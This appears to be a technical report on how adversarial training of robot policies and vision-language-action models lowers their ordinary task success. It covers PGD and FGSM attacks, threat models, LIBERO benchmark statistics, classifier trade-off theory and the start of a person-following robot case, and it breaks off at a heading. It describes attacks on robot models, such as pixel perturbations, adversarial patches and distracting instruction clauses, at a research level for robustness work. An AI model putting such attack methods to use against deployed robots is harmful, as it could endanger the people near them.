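# Loss of Ordinary Task Success When Robot Policies Are Adversarially Trained

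## Adversarial training of robot policies and how its cost is measured

Adversarial training is meant to make a neural network withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. During training, an algorithm searches within a set limit for the change that most damages the network's output, and the network then learns from the changed example. The method comes from research on image classifiers, and roboticists adopted it because learned robot controllers have the same weakness. Some of them found that it made their robots worse at ordinary tasks. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a robot that follows a person around. It passed all seven test scenarios after standard training and none after the strictest version of robust training. Most later cases are less clear-cut, and in many the size of the loss depends on how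 the experimenters measured it.

### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's sensor readings, and sometimes an instruction, into actions. It can be a small network, such as the nine-layer one that the person-following robot used to map a laser scan of 541 distances to one of seven motor commands.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a much larger policy, built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs robot actions. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into three parts. The visual encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one for each small square of the picture. The language encoder does the same for the words of the instruction. The backbone, which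 holds most of the parameters, takes both lists and produces the action, which for a robot arm is usually seven numbers (three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper). Some defences retrain only the visual encoder.

Policies learn mainly through imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task and the network learns to reproduce their action for each recorded observation. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries the task itself and learns to favor actions that earned reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), for instance, a policy attempts each task 20 times per round of training. An adversary in imitation learning alters stored images, while one in reinforcement learning can act as the robot moves, by falsifying a sensor reading or shoving the robot.

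### The min-max objective and one training step

Standard training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average error over *n* recorded examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an observation, $y_i$ the demonstrated action, $f_\theta$ the policy and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that grows with the error. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside the sum:

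$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

The disturbance $\delta_i$ can take any value within the perturbation budget ε. The ∞ sign means that the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel, so with ε = 8/255 each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on its 0–255 scale. The target action $y_i$ stays the same, because a slightly altered picture of a bowl still requires the same movement. When ε = 0, the second formula reduces to the first. In reinforcement learning, reward replaces the loss, so the policy maximises expected reward and the adversary minimises it.

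Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that takes several gradient steps and stays within the budget. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, used PGD to attack VLA models, with ten steps of size ε/4 and ε = 8/255. With those settings, one step of adversarial training would go like this:

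1. Draw a batch of images with their demonstrated actions, and start δ at zero or at random values inside the budget.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and move every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut any total change beyond 8 levels back to 8, and keep all values between 0 and 255. This is the projection.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 nine more times.
5. Run the network on the altered images, compare its output with the original actions, and update θ to reduce the error.

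A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four rounds. In the remaining six, the search can reverse the direction of pixels whose gradient has changed sign. The method takes a lot of computation because all ten rounds run before each update of θ.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one step, of full size ε, but it is a much weaker search. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model of about seven billion parameters, completed 96.5% of undisturbed episodes. With the same perturbation budget, FGSM reduced this to 83.5% and ten-step PGD reduced it to 18.2%. A policy attacked only with FGSM can therefore look far more robust than it is.

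Interval bound propagation is a stricter method. It sends ranges of values through the network instead of single values to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and training then lowers that bound. Unlike PGD, this gives a guarantee, but the bound can lie well above the real worst case, so the network may lose ordinary task success by guarding against disturbances that could not have hurt it. Lechner and colleagues trained their laser network this way and used FGSM to train a separate camera network that read the operator's gestures. Their zero out of seven is therefore a result about certified training and does not show how much task success is lost with PGD.

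### What the adversary may change

A threat model states what the adversary may change and by how much. The cases in the literature differ a lot here.

| What changes | How far |
|---|---|
| Every pixel of a camera image | 1 or 2 levels per pixel for the gesture camera, 8 or so for VLA models |
| One patch of the image | Any colours at all, inside a small square |
| Laser scans, joint readings, position estimates | A permitted range for each reading, or noise of a given size |
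| Actions | Noise on the command, a delay, or a dropped command |
| Forces on the robot | A push of limited strength |
| The instruction | Rewording, typing errors, or irrelevant extra clauses |
| Lighting and camera position | A range of brightness, angle or distance |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, but altering every pixel requires access to the image data on its way to the policy, while a patch can be a printed sticker on the table. Xu and colleagues used patches of 50 by 50 pixels in images of 224 by 224, about 5% of the picture. Trinh and colleagues treat their pixel attacks as a worst-case diagnostic and do not claim that the same disturbance would work in the physical world. Lighting is closer to everyday conditions, and *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) uses it as the disturbance for VLA models.

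### Nominal success, robust success and nominal loss

Nominal success, which many papers call clean success, is the share of episodes that a policy completes when nothing disturbs it. Robust success is the share it completes under a stated disturbance. Nominal loss is the nominal success after standard training minus the nominal success after adversarial training, in percentage points.

The VLA experiments mostly measure these on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the positions of objects, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the arm should do with them, and Long requires several actions in sequence, such as putting both moka pots on the stove. A program checks whether the arm has completed the task. The standard evaluation, as described in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), runs 50 episodes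 per task, or 2,000 per seed and 6,000 over three seeds.

A large rise in robust success does not show whether nominal success has fallen, or by how much. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reports that policies under a patch attack on both cameras completed 22.2% of Goal episodes, and that a defence learned on the Spatial suite raised this to 87.2%, a gain of 65 points. Measuring any nominal loss requires running the defended and undefended policies again without the patches.

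The same drop in percentage points can also be a different relative loss. A fall from 96% to 94% and a fall from 20% to 18% are both 2 points, but the first policy has lost about 2% of its successes and the second has lost 10%. The first policy's failures have also risen by half, from four to six per hundred episodes, and an operator who has to clean up after each failure will care most about that increase. This report uses percentage points by default, and they need to be given alongside the starting success rate.

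Nominal success depends on the test as well as the policy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, measured 92.5% for OpenVLA-OFT with episodes of at most 220 steps. Trinh and colleagues, who allowed 300 steps, got 96.5%. The failure rates Xu and colleagues report for the four suites imply an average success rate of 97.2%. The step limit is probably only part of the reason for the differences, since the three groups did not all use the same model files or software. None of these results involved adversarial training, yet they span almost 5 points, which is more than some of the losses one would like to detect. Subtracting one success rate from another is safe only when both come from the same test.

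### Accuracy per step and success per episode

Research on image classifiers reports accuracy on single images, but a robot acts in a closed loop, where each action changes what it senses next and errors can accumulate.

Suppose an episode lasts 220 steps and any serious error makes it fail. If the policy gets each step right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, it completes 0.999²²⁰ ≈ 80% of its episodes. At 99.8% per step, it completes 64%. This drop of 0.1 percentage points in per-step accuracy would look negligible in a table of classifier results, but it lowers task success by 16 points. At 99% per step, the policy completes only 11% of its episodes.

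Real errors are not independent, and one can make the next more likely. An arm that reaches slightly too far left then sees the scene from a position that the demonstrations never covered, where its next action is less reliable. But many errors do no harm, because the next observation lets the policy correct them. Lechner and colleagues' standard laser network chose the right command for only 84.7% of validation scans. If every error had caused a failure, the network would have had less than a 1% chance of completing 30 steps, yet it passed every scenario. Their gesture network also tolerated some loss of accuracy. Adversarial training with a budget of one colour level lowered its accuracy on undisturbed validation images from 98.4% to 92.8%, but the number of misread gestures that switched the robot on or off stayed at two over the seven scenarios. With a budget of two levels, accuracy fell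 to 71.9% and the number of these misreadings rose to 18.

A loss in accuracy can compound over an episode or have no effect on its outcome, depending on which steps go wrong and whether the robot can recover. The loss in task success therefore can't be calculated from the loss in accuracy alone, and measuring it requires running the episodes.

### How many episodes a claim needs

A success rate from a finite number of episodes carries random error, and small nominal losses disappear in it quickly. For two policies with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent episodes per policy that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is roughly

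$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 96% to 94%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0948 / 0.0004, or about 1,860 episodes per policy. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, a fall from 96% to 95% takes about 6,700. Larger gaps need far fewer episodes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a figure of about 356 trials per policy for telling 60% from 70%. Near 95% success, the full LIBERO protocol of 2,000 episodes can just detect a 2-point loss, while a single suite of 500 episodes can detect a loss of about 4 points.

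Tests on physical robots are less able to detect a loss. With 40 trials per policy and a starting success rate of 95%, the rate has to fall by about 22 points before the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Even 40 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about 7%. A policy that fails in a share *q* of all episodes gets through 40 trials without failing with probability (1 − *q*)⁴⁰, which stays above 5% until *q* exceeds 7.2%. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials gives 7.5%. Estimates for single tasks are even less certain. *RoboLab* (2026), which ran ten episodes per task, gives the 95% interval around one task's success rate as plus or minus 30 points near 50% and plus or minus 19 near 90%, and recommends at least 100 episodes for comparing policies task by task.

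Starting both policies from the same initial scenes makes a difference between them easier to detect, because the comparison then depends only on scenes where one succeeds and the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to separate policies 20 points apart, fewer than two independent groups would need. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) used pairing on LIBERO to detect a difference in failure rate of 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.82. Its analysis averaged the three runs from each of 2,000 starting scenes before computing the interval, because runs from the same scene are not independent. Papers that treat such runs as independent will report intervals that are too narrow.

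Probably not much of the published record meets these standards. *Physical AI* cites an audit of LIBERO results which found that many reported improvements lack statistical significance. A reported loss of 1 or 2 points deserves the same suspicion as a reported gain.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Enough episodes can establish that two policies differ. They cannot show that the adversary caused the difference, and for that the experiment needs controls.

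The most relevant control for VLA models is equal extra fine-tuning without an adversary. Hardening usually starts from a finished policy and trains it further, so the hardened policy has had more training than the one it is compared with. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes, in 93% after further ordinary training, and in 91% after the same amount of adversarial training. The adversarially trained policy is 1 point better than the starting policy but 2 points worse than the matched control. Extra training may also explain a result from Xu and colleagues, who compared OpenVLA with its original visual encoder and with an adversarially fine-tuned one. On the Goal suite, the failure rate without disturbances fell from 26.9% to 22.8% with the fine-tuned encoder. The adversary itself may have helped instead, and comparing only two versions of the encoder can't separate these explanations.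 A control can match either the number of updates or the amount of computation, which differ because a PGD update takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as an ordinary one. Matching updates isolates the effect of the adversary, while matching computation is more useful to a team with a fixed budget.

Measuring the loss of task success also requires several training seeds, because the same procedure with a different random seed yields a different network. Running 6,000 episodes with one network measures that network's performance very precisely but doesn't show how a network trained with another seed would perform. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports these two kinds of uncertainty separately, giving the spread across three training seeds for each policy and an interval for the finite number of episodes. Readers have to check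 whether a paper's "three seeds" were used for training or only for evaluation. Trinh and colleagues tested released models under three seeds, so their spread reflects only the evaluation.

Finally, the baseline success rate has to be well above zero. Trinh and colleagues ran OpenVLA-7B, an openly available VLA model, on a simulated task that asks a robot to pick up a Coke can. It succeeded in 10% of the undisturbed episodes, where earlier work had reported 30–60%. The attacks raised its success rate, by 28 points under FGSM and by 33 under PGD. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the model failing in some systematic way that the disturbance interrupted. They rightly exclude the task from their comparisons, since a policy that almost always fails has little success to lose and any change may help it. Success rates near zero also make it hard to compare robust success. RD-VLA, the smallest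 model in that study, scored 0.0% under PGD with budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255, so its success rate could not be used to tell whether the stronger attack was any worse.

### Rankings with and without disturbance

LIBERO-MOR tests whether the policy with the best nominal success is also the most robust, using seven VLA models. If this were always true, a single number would be enough to compare policies. Chen and colleagues ran each model on 200 undisturbed episodes and 13,200 disturbed ones. The disturbances were of 22 kinds, each at three strengths, and included blur, noisy joint readings, delayed actions and distracting instructions.

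| Model | Undisturbed success (%) | Disturbed success (%) | Points lost | Share of success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 50.2 |

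The two rankings differ, though less than the paper's emphasis on reordering suggests. CogACT moves from fifth place to third, past GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, and the order of the other models doesn't change. Those three models' nominal scores are within 1 point of each other, or two episodes out of 200, so their original order meant little. The more solid finding is that GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA have identical nominal success but end up almost 8 points apart under disturbance. Nominal success near the top of the scale does not distinguish them. UniVLA loses fewer points than AVA-VLA but keeps a smaller share of its nominal success, so the two ways of stating a loss rank them differently.

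The averages also combine very different results. OpenVLA-OFT keeps roughly two thirds of its success under the other changes to the instruction, but only 0.4% when the instruction contains a distracting clause.

Chen and colleagues applied their disturbances only at test time, to existing models, so the benchmark measures robustness but not how much ordinary task success is lost in gaining it. They also drew the disturbances from a fixed set without searching for the worst one, which can affect how models rank. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, OpenVLA-OFT beat DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes out a plan before it acts, by 83.5% to 55.8% under FGSM, but DeepThinkVLA won by 49.8% to 18.2% under PGD with the same budget.

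## The same loss in image classifiers, and why it occurs

Researchers first measured this loss on image classifiers, which are much easier to study than robots because a classifier's outputs don't affect its later inputs. Clean accuracy, the share of test images a classifier labels correctly without an adversary, corresponds to nominal success. Robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly with an adversary, corresponds to robust success.

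The usual test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) report that a network with standard training reached 95.3% clean accuracy. The same architecture reached 88.6% when they trained it with TRADES, their variant of adversarial training, with perturbations limited to about 8 colour levels. The TRADES network had 49.1% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, where networks with standard training score close to zero. Later robust classifiers do better, but the gap of nearly 7 points in clean accuracy is typical of the period when researchers developed the main explanations.

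The loss grows with the strength of the adversary used in training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 against adversaries of different strengths, then attacked each version at the strength it had trained against.

| Training budget (colour levels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
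|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2 | – | – |
| 2 | 89.6 | 69.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 12.6 |

Each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubled the loss. At a budget of 8 levels, filling half of every training batch with unaltered images raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, a small budget caused no loss, and even a very large one caused a loss of only 2 points.

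### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some of the loss may be unavoidable, and they built a simple data model in which they could prove it. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, agrees with the label with probability *p*. The other *d* features are each only slightly related to it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

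With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 is centered 0.03 from zero on the correct side, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

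An adversary that can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes these features look exactly like those of the other class. The averaging classifier's accuracy drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature still works, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

The theorem covers every possible classifier on this data. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and ε ≥ 2η, then

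$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both, which is the highest robust accuracy the bound allows at δ = 0.05.

The loss comes from inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. These conflicts make up 5% of undisturbed inputs, where the strong feature is wrong, and 95% of attacked inputs, where the weak features are wrong. If a classifier follows the strong feature in a share *c* of these conflicts, and gives the shared answer when the features agree, its clean accuracy is 1 − 0.05*c* and its robust accuracy is 0.95*c*, because the shared answer is right in undisturbed data and wrong under attack. For 99% clean accuracy,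 *c* can be at most 0.2, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. More data can't help, since the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of conflict apart.

The bound holds only if the adversary's budget ε is at least 2η, which is 0.06 in the example, and the strong feature is safe only while ε is below 1. The strong feature must also be imperfect, because with *p* = 1 it would give full accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved separately, for a standard type of linear classifier, that ordinary training finds the fragile solution (over 99% clean accuracy, under 1% robust accuracy) and adversarial training finds the one with accuracy *p* on both.

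Photographs may not resemble this model. Tsipras and colleagues' evidence comes from linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. After standard training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels with little relation to the label, and after adversarial training it gave them none. As they let standard training use more of these weakly related pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. These results fit the theory, but the task is very easy.

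### Which trade-offs are unavoidable

The trade-off can also arise without any division into strong and weak features. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the optimal classifiers for two classes of normally distributed points with means +μ and −μ. If both classes are equally common, the same classifier is optimal with and without an adversary, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. If one class is rarer, the most robust classifier and the most accurate one on clean data have different decision boundaries. The most robust classifier behaves as if the adversary had moved the class means closer together, so it relies more on which class is common and moves the boundary further towards the rare one.

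With means at +1 and −1, a rare class making up 20% of the data, and ε = 0.5, their formulas give an ordinary boundary of 0.69 and a robust boundary of 1.39. Moving from the ordinary boundary to the robust one lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. All of the clean loss comes from the rare class, whose error rate rises from 38% to 65%, while the common class's error rate falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. This result holds for any amount of data, any network and any training method.

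Even in simple models, the loss of accuracy also depends on which features the adversary attacks. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analysed linear classifiers whose inputs come in blocks, some more useful for the prediction and some easier to attack. They found that training can defend some directions in the data without losing accuracy, while in others every gain in robustness reduces accuracy.

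### TRADES and the choice of a balance

Where the two goals conflict, someone has to decide how much of each to accept, and TRADES makes this choice explicit. Zhang and colleagues start from an identity:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Natural error, the first term on the right, is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lies within ε of the decision boundary, so a permitted change can flip the answer. The TRADES network with 88.6% clean accuracy had a natural error of 11.4% and a boundary error under PGD of 39.5%, for a total robust error of 50.9%.

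These errors are counts of right and wrong answers, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. TRADES replaces them with two smooth losses:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big\{\mathcal L\big(f(X),Y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{X'\in\mathbb B(X,\varepsilon)}\mathcal L\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on unaltered images. The second term compares the network's output on the altered image X′ with its output on the original, without using the label, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Ordinary adversarial training has only one term, which compares the output on the altered image with the correct label.

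The weight 1/λ controls how strongly training pushes the network to give consistent answers. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. A single reported loss of clean accuracy therefore applies only to the weight used.

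In an artificial example from the same paper, a line consists of stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because the adversary can always move a point into the next stripe. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without the adversary. As the weight on consistency falls to zero, TRADES approaches the first classifier, and as the weight grows without limit, it approaches the second. The example is extreme because the correct answer changes within the adversary's budget, which normally doesn't happen with photographs and a budget of 8 levels.

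### The argument that images are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued from this difference that the trade-off is not inherent. They measured how far each image is from the nearest image of another class, taking distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 colour levels, while the adversary can change each pixel by at most 8 levels. In the other three datasets they tested, the smallest distance was also well above the adversary's limit, after they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

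If all images of different classes are at least 2*r* apart, assigning each image to the class with the nearest member is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than *r*. An image moved by less than *r* is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be about 27 levels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the artificial data in the theorem lacks this separation, because its classes follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit and therefore overlap.

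Applying the rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, though, and the measurements cover only finite datasets. A finite sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the separation test, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Two random points with 10,000 weak features will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the adversary's budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements don't guarantee accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution. The separation argument shows that the benchmark images themselves don't force a trade-off, but it doesn't show that a network could learn to avoid one on new images.

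Human vision is the other common argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people recognise objects accurately and don't notice changes of a few colour levels. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts human vision as proof that good robust classifiers exist, but treats whether an algorithm can learn one from data as a separate question.

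Yang and colleagues' experiments are probably more useful here than their theorem. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 under standard training. Robust accuracy fell more, from about 93% on training images to 43.5% on test images. The network had therefore learned a nearly robust solution for the training images that did not generalize to new ones.

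Better generalisation should then reduce the loss, and Yang and colleagues tested this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout reduced the clean loss of one TRADES network from 4.0 to 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy by 8 points. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the clean loss only from 8.3 to 7.4 points. Training methods are clearly part of the cause, but dropout did not remove most of the CIFAR-10 loss.

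### How correct extra examples can hurt

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern and attributed it to a lack of data. Their CIFAR-10 networks fitted every training image under both methods, yet accuracy on clean test images was 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The network was evidently large enough to fit the altered images, but this did not explain why fitting them made it less accurate on new images, since the altered images were all correctly labelled.

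Their follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), shows how this can happen with a small example. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of three inputs, and the true weights on the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which gives no information about those two weights, so a training method that favors small weights sets both to 0. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, shows that the two weights sum to 1, and the smallest solution is 0.5 for each. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5.

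Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each input varies in practice. If the mean squares of the two inputs are 1 and 10, the expected squared error was 1 × 1² = 1 and becomes 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75. A true example has nearly tripled the error. The general result of Raghunathan and colleagues splits the effect in two:

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

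Here *v* is the part of the true weights that the extra data newly determines, *w* is the part still undetermined, and Σ measures how much the inputs vary. The first term is never negative, but the second can be, and the error rises when their sum is negative. In the example they are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. Once there are enough examples to determine all the weights, *w* is zero and the extra data no longer increases the error.

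On this account, adversarial training requires a network to behave correctly in a small neighbourhood of each training image, and with few images the network does so in a way that distorts its behaviour elsewhere. More data should therefore reduce the loss. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, the gap in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. They extrapolate that the gap would vanish with enough data, but CIFAR-10, with only 50,000 training images, is too small to test this.

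Extra images without labels also help. In robust self-training, a network with standard training labels the extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on all the images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off in linear regression with noiseless data. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, it reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
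|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Standard, with extra images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD), with extra images | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The fair comparison is with standard training on the same extra images. By that measure, ten times as many images cut the accuracy loss by about two fifths, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Researchers are still working to reconcile ordinary accuracy with robustness, for example in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

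The effect of dataset size is less settled than this suggests, because Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as the number grew. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile these findings. It shows that with a weak adversary, the gap first widens and then narrows as data accumulates, so whether more data widens or narrows the gap would depend on how much data an experiment starts with.

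Whether clean accuracy falls also depends on the type of disturbance. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image, clean accuracy went from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy under the worst of these changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

### What changes when the network controls a robot

Fragile features should also matter for robot policies, at least those that use cameras. A network with more features can pool weaker ones, and an adversary needs a smaller perturbation to exploit weaker features. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the required perturbation shrinks with the square root of the number of features. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 values and the person-following robot's laser scan has 541, so by this formula the camera policy would be vulnerable to perturbations about 17 times smaller. The true ratio is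 surely different, because real pixels are far from independent. Still, this explanation predicts that camera policies will have a larger loss than policies with a few dozen sensor readings, and that the loss will persist however many demonstrations the policy has.

The finite-data account predicts that it won't. Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, and consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 50 demonstrations of 220 steps provide 11,000 images but only 50 independent attempts at the task. Adversarial training could do a lot of harm with so little data, although the MNIST results suggest it might also help. Reinforcement learning in simulation is a good test of this account, since the simulator can generate as much experience as the available computing power allows. If scarce data is the main cause, walking robots trained this way should lose little ordinary task success.

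Continuous actions remove the decision boundary. An arm that moves 10.1 mm instead of 10 has made an error that usually doesn't matter, so there is no exact counterpart of boundary error. What matters instead is how sharply the action changes with the observation. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved a bound that covers this case. If *R* is half the mean squared error on undisturbed inputs and $R_\varepsilon$ is the same under attack, then for a single output value

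$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\;\ge\;\tfrac16\max\Big\{\mathbb E\sup_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(X+\Delta)-f(X)|^2,\;\;\mathbb E|Y-Y'|^2\Big\}$$

The first quantity in the braces measures how far the output can jump within the budget. If an allowed disturbance can flip a gripper command between 0 and 1 on 6% of steps, the two errors sum to at least 0.01, so an ordinary error of 0.001 means an error of at least 0.009 under attack. A smoother policy avoids the jump but may close the gripper too early or too late. The loss should therefore be concentrated at contact and at other moments when the right action changes abruptly. The class-imbalance result supports this expectation, because closing the gripper is rare in most recordings and robust training would push the policy towards the common command.

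The second quantity compares two actions, *Y* and *Y*′, that demonstrators chose for the same observation. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right, a policy that minimises squared error steers straight into it, even without an adversary. Both recorded actions would have succeeded, so prediction error here is a poor measure of task success. Even a policy that goes left for some images and right for others must steer towards the middle for some images in between if its output varies continuously. Adversarial training could widen the range of such images by forcing the output to change more gradually.

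Feedback is the hardest difference to deal with, because all of these theories assume that the network's answers don't affect the test inputs. Training on disturbed inputs might help a policy stay on course after a small drift, but only if the right response to the drift is the action it has learned. In camera images, a displaced arm usually changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels, so the budget doesn't cover it. In joint readings or position estimates, a disturbance of 2 cm looks the same as a real displacement of 2 cm, and the adversarially trained policy learns to give the same action for both. If the task needs a correction at 1 cm, the correct action changes within the budget, as in the striped example, and more data won't remove the loss. For policies that use such readings, the loss should rise steeply once the budget exceeds the precision the task requires.

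## A person-following robot and a simulated car

In 2021, Lechner and colleagues ran an early test of adversarial training on a physical machine, a person-following robot whose networks are tiny by current standards. The robot has four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. An operator switches the robot on and off with gestures, and while it is on, it keeps facing the operator from about a metre away. One network recognises the gestures, and another uses the laser data to choose the movements. No hand-written rule corrects either network, so the robot's behaviour depends directly on what they have learned.

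### The gesture network

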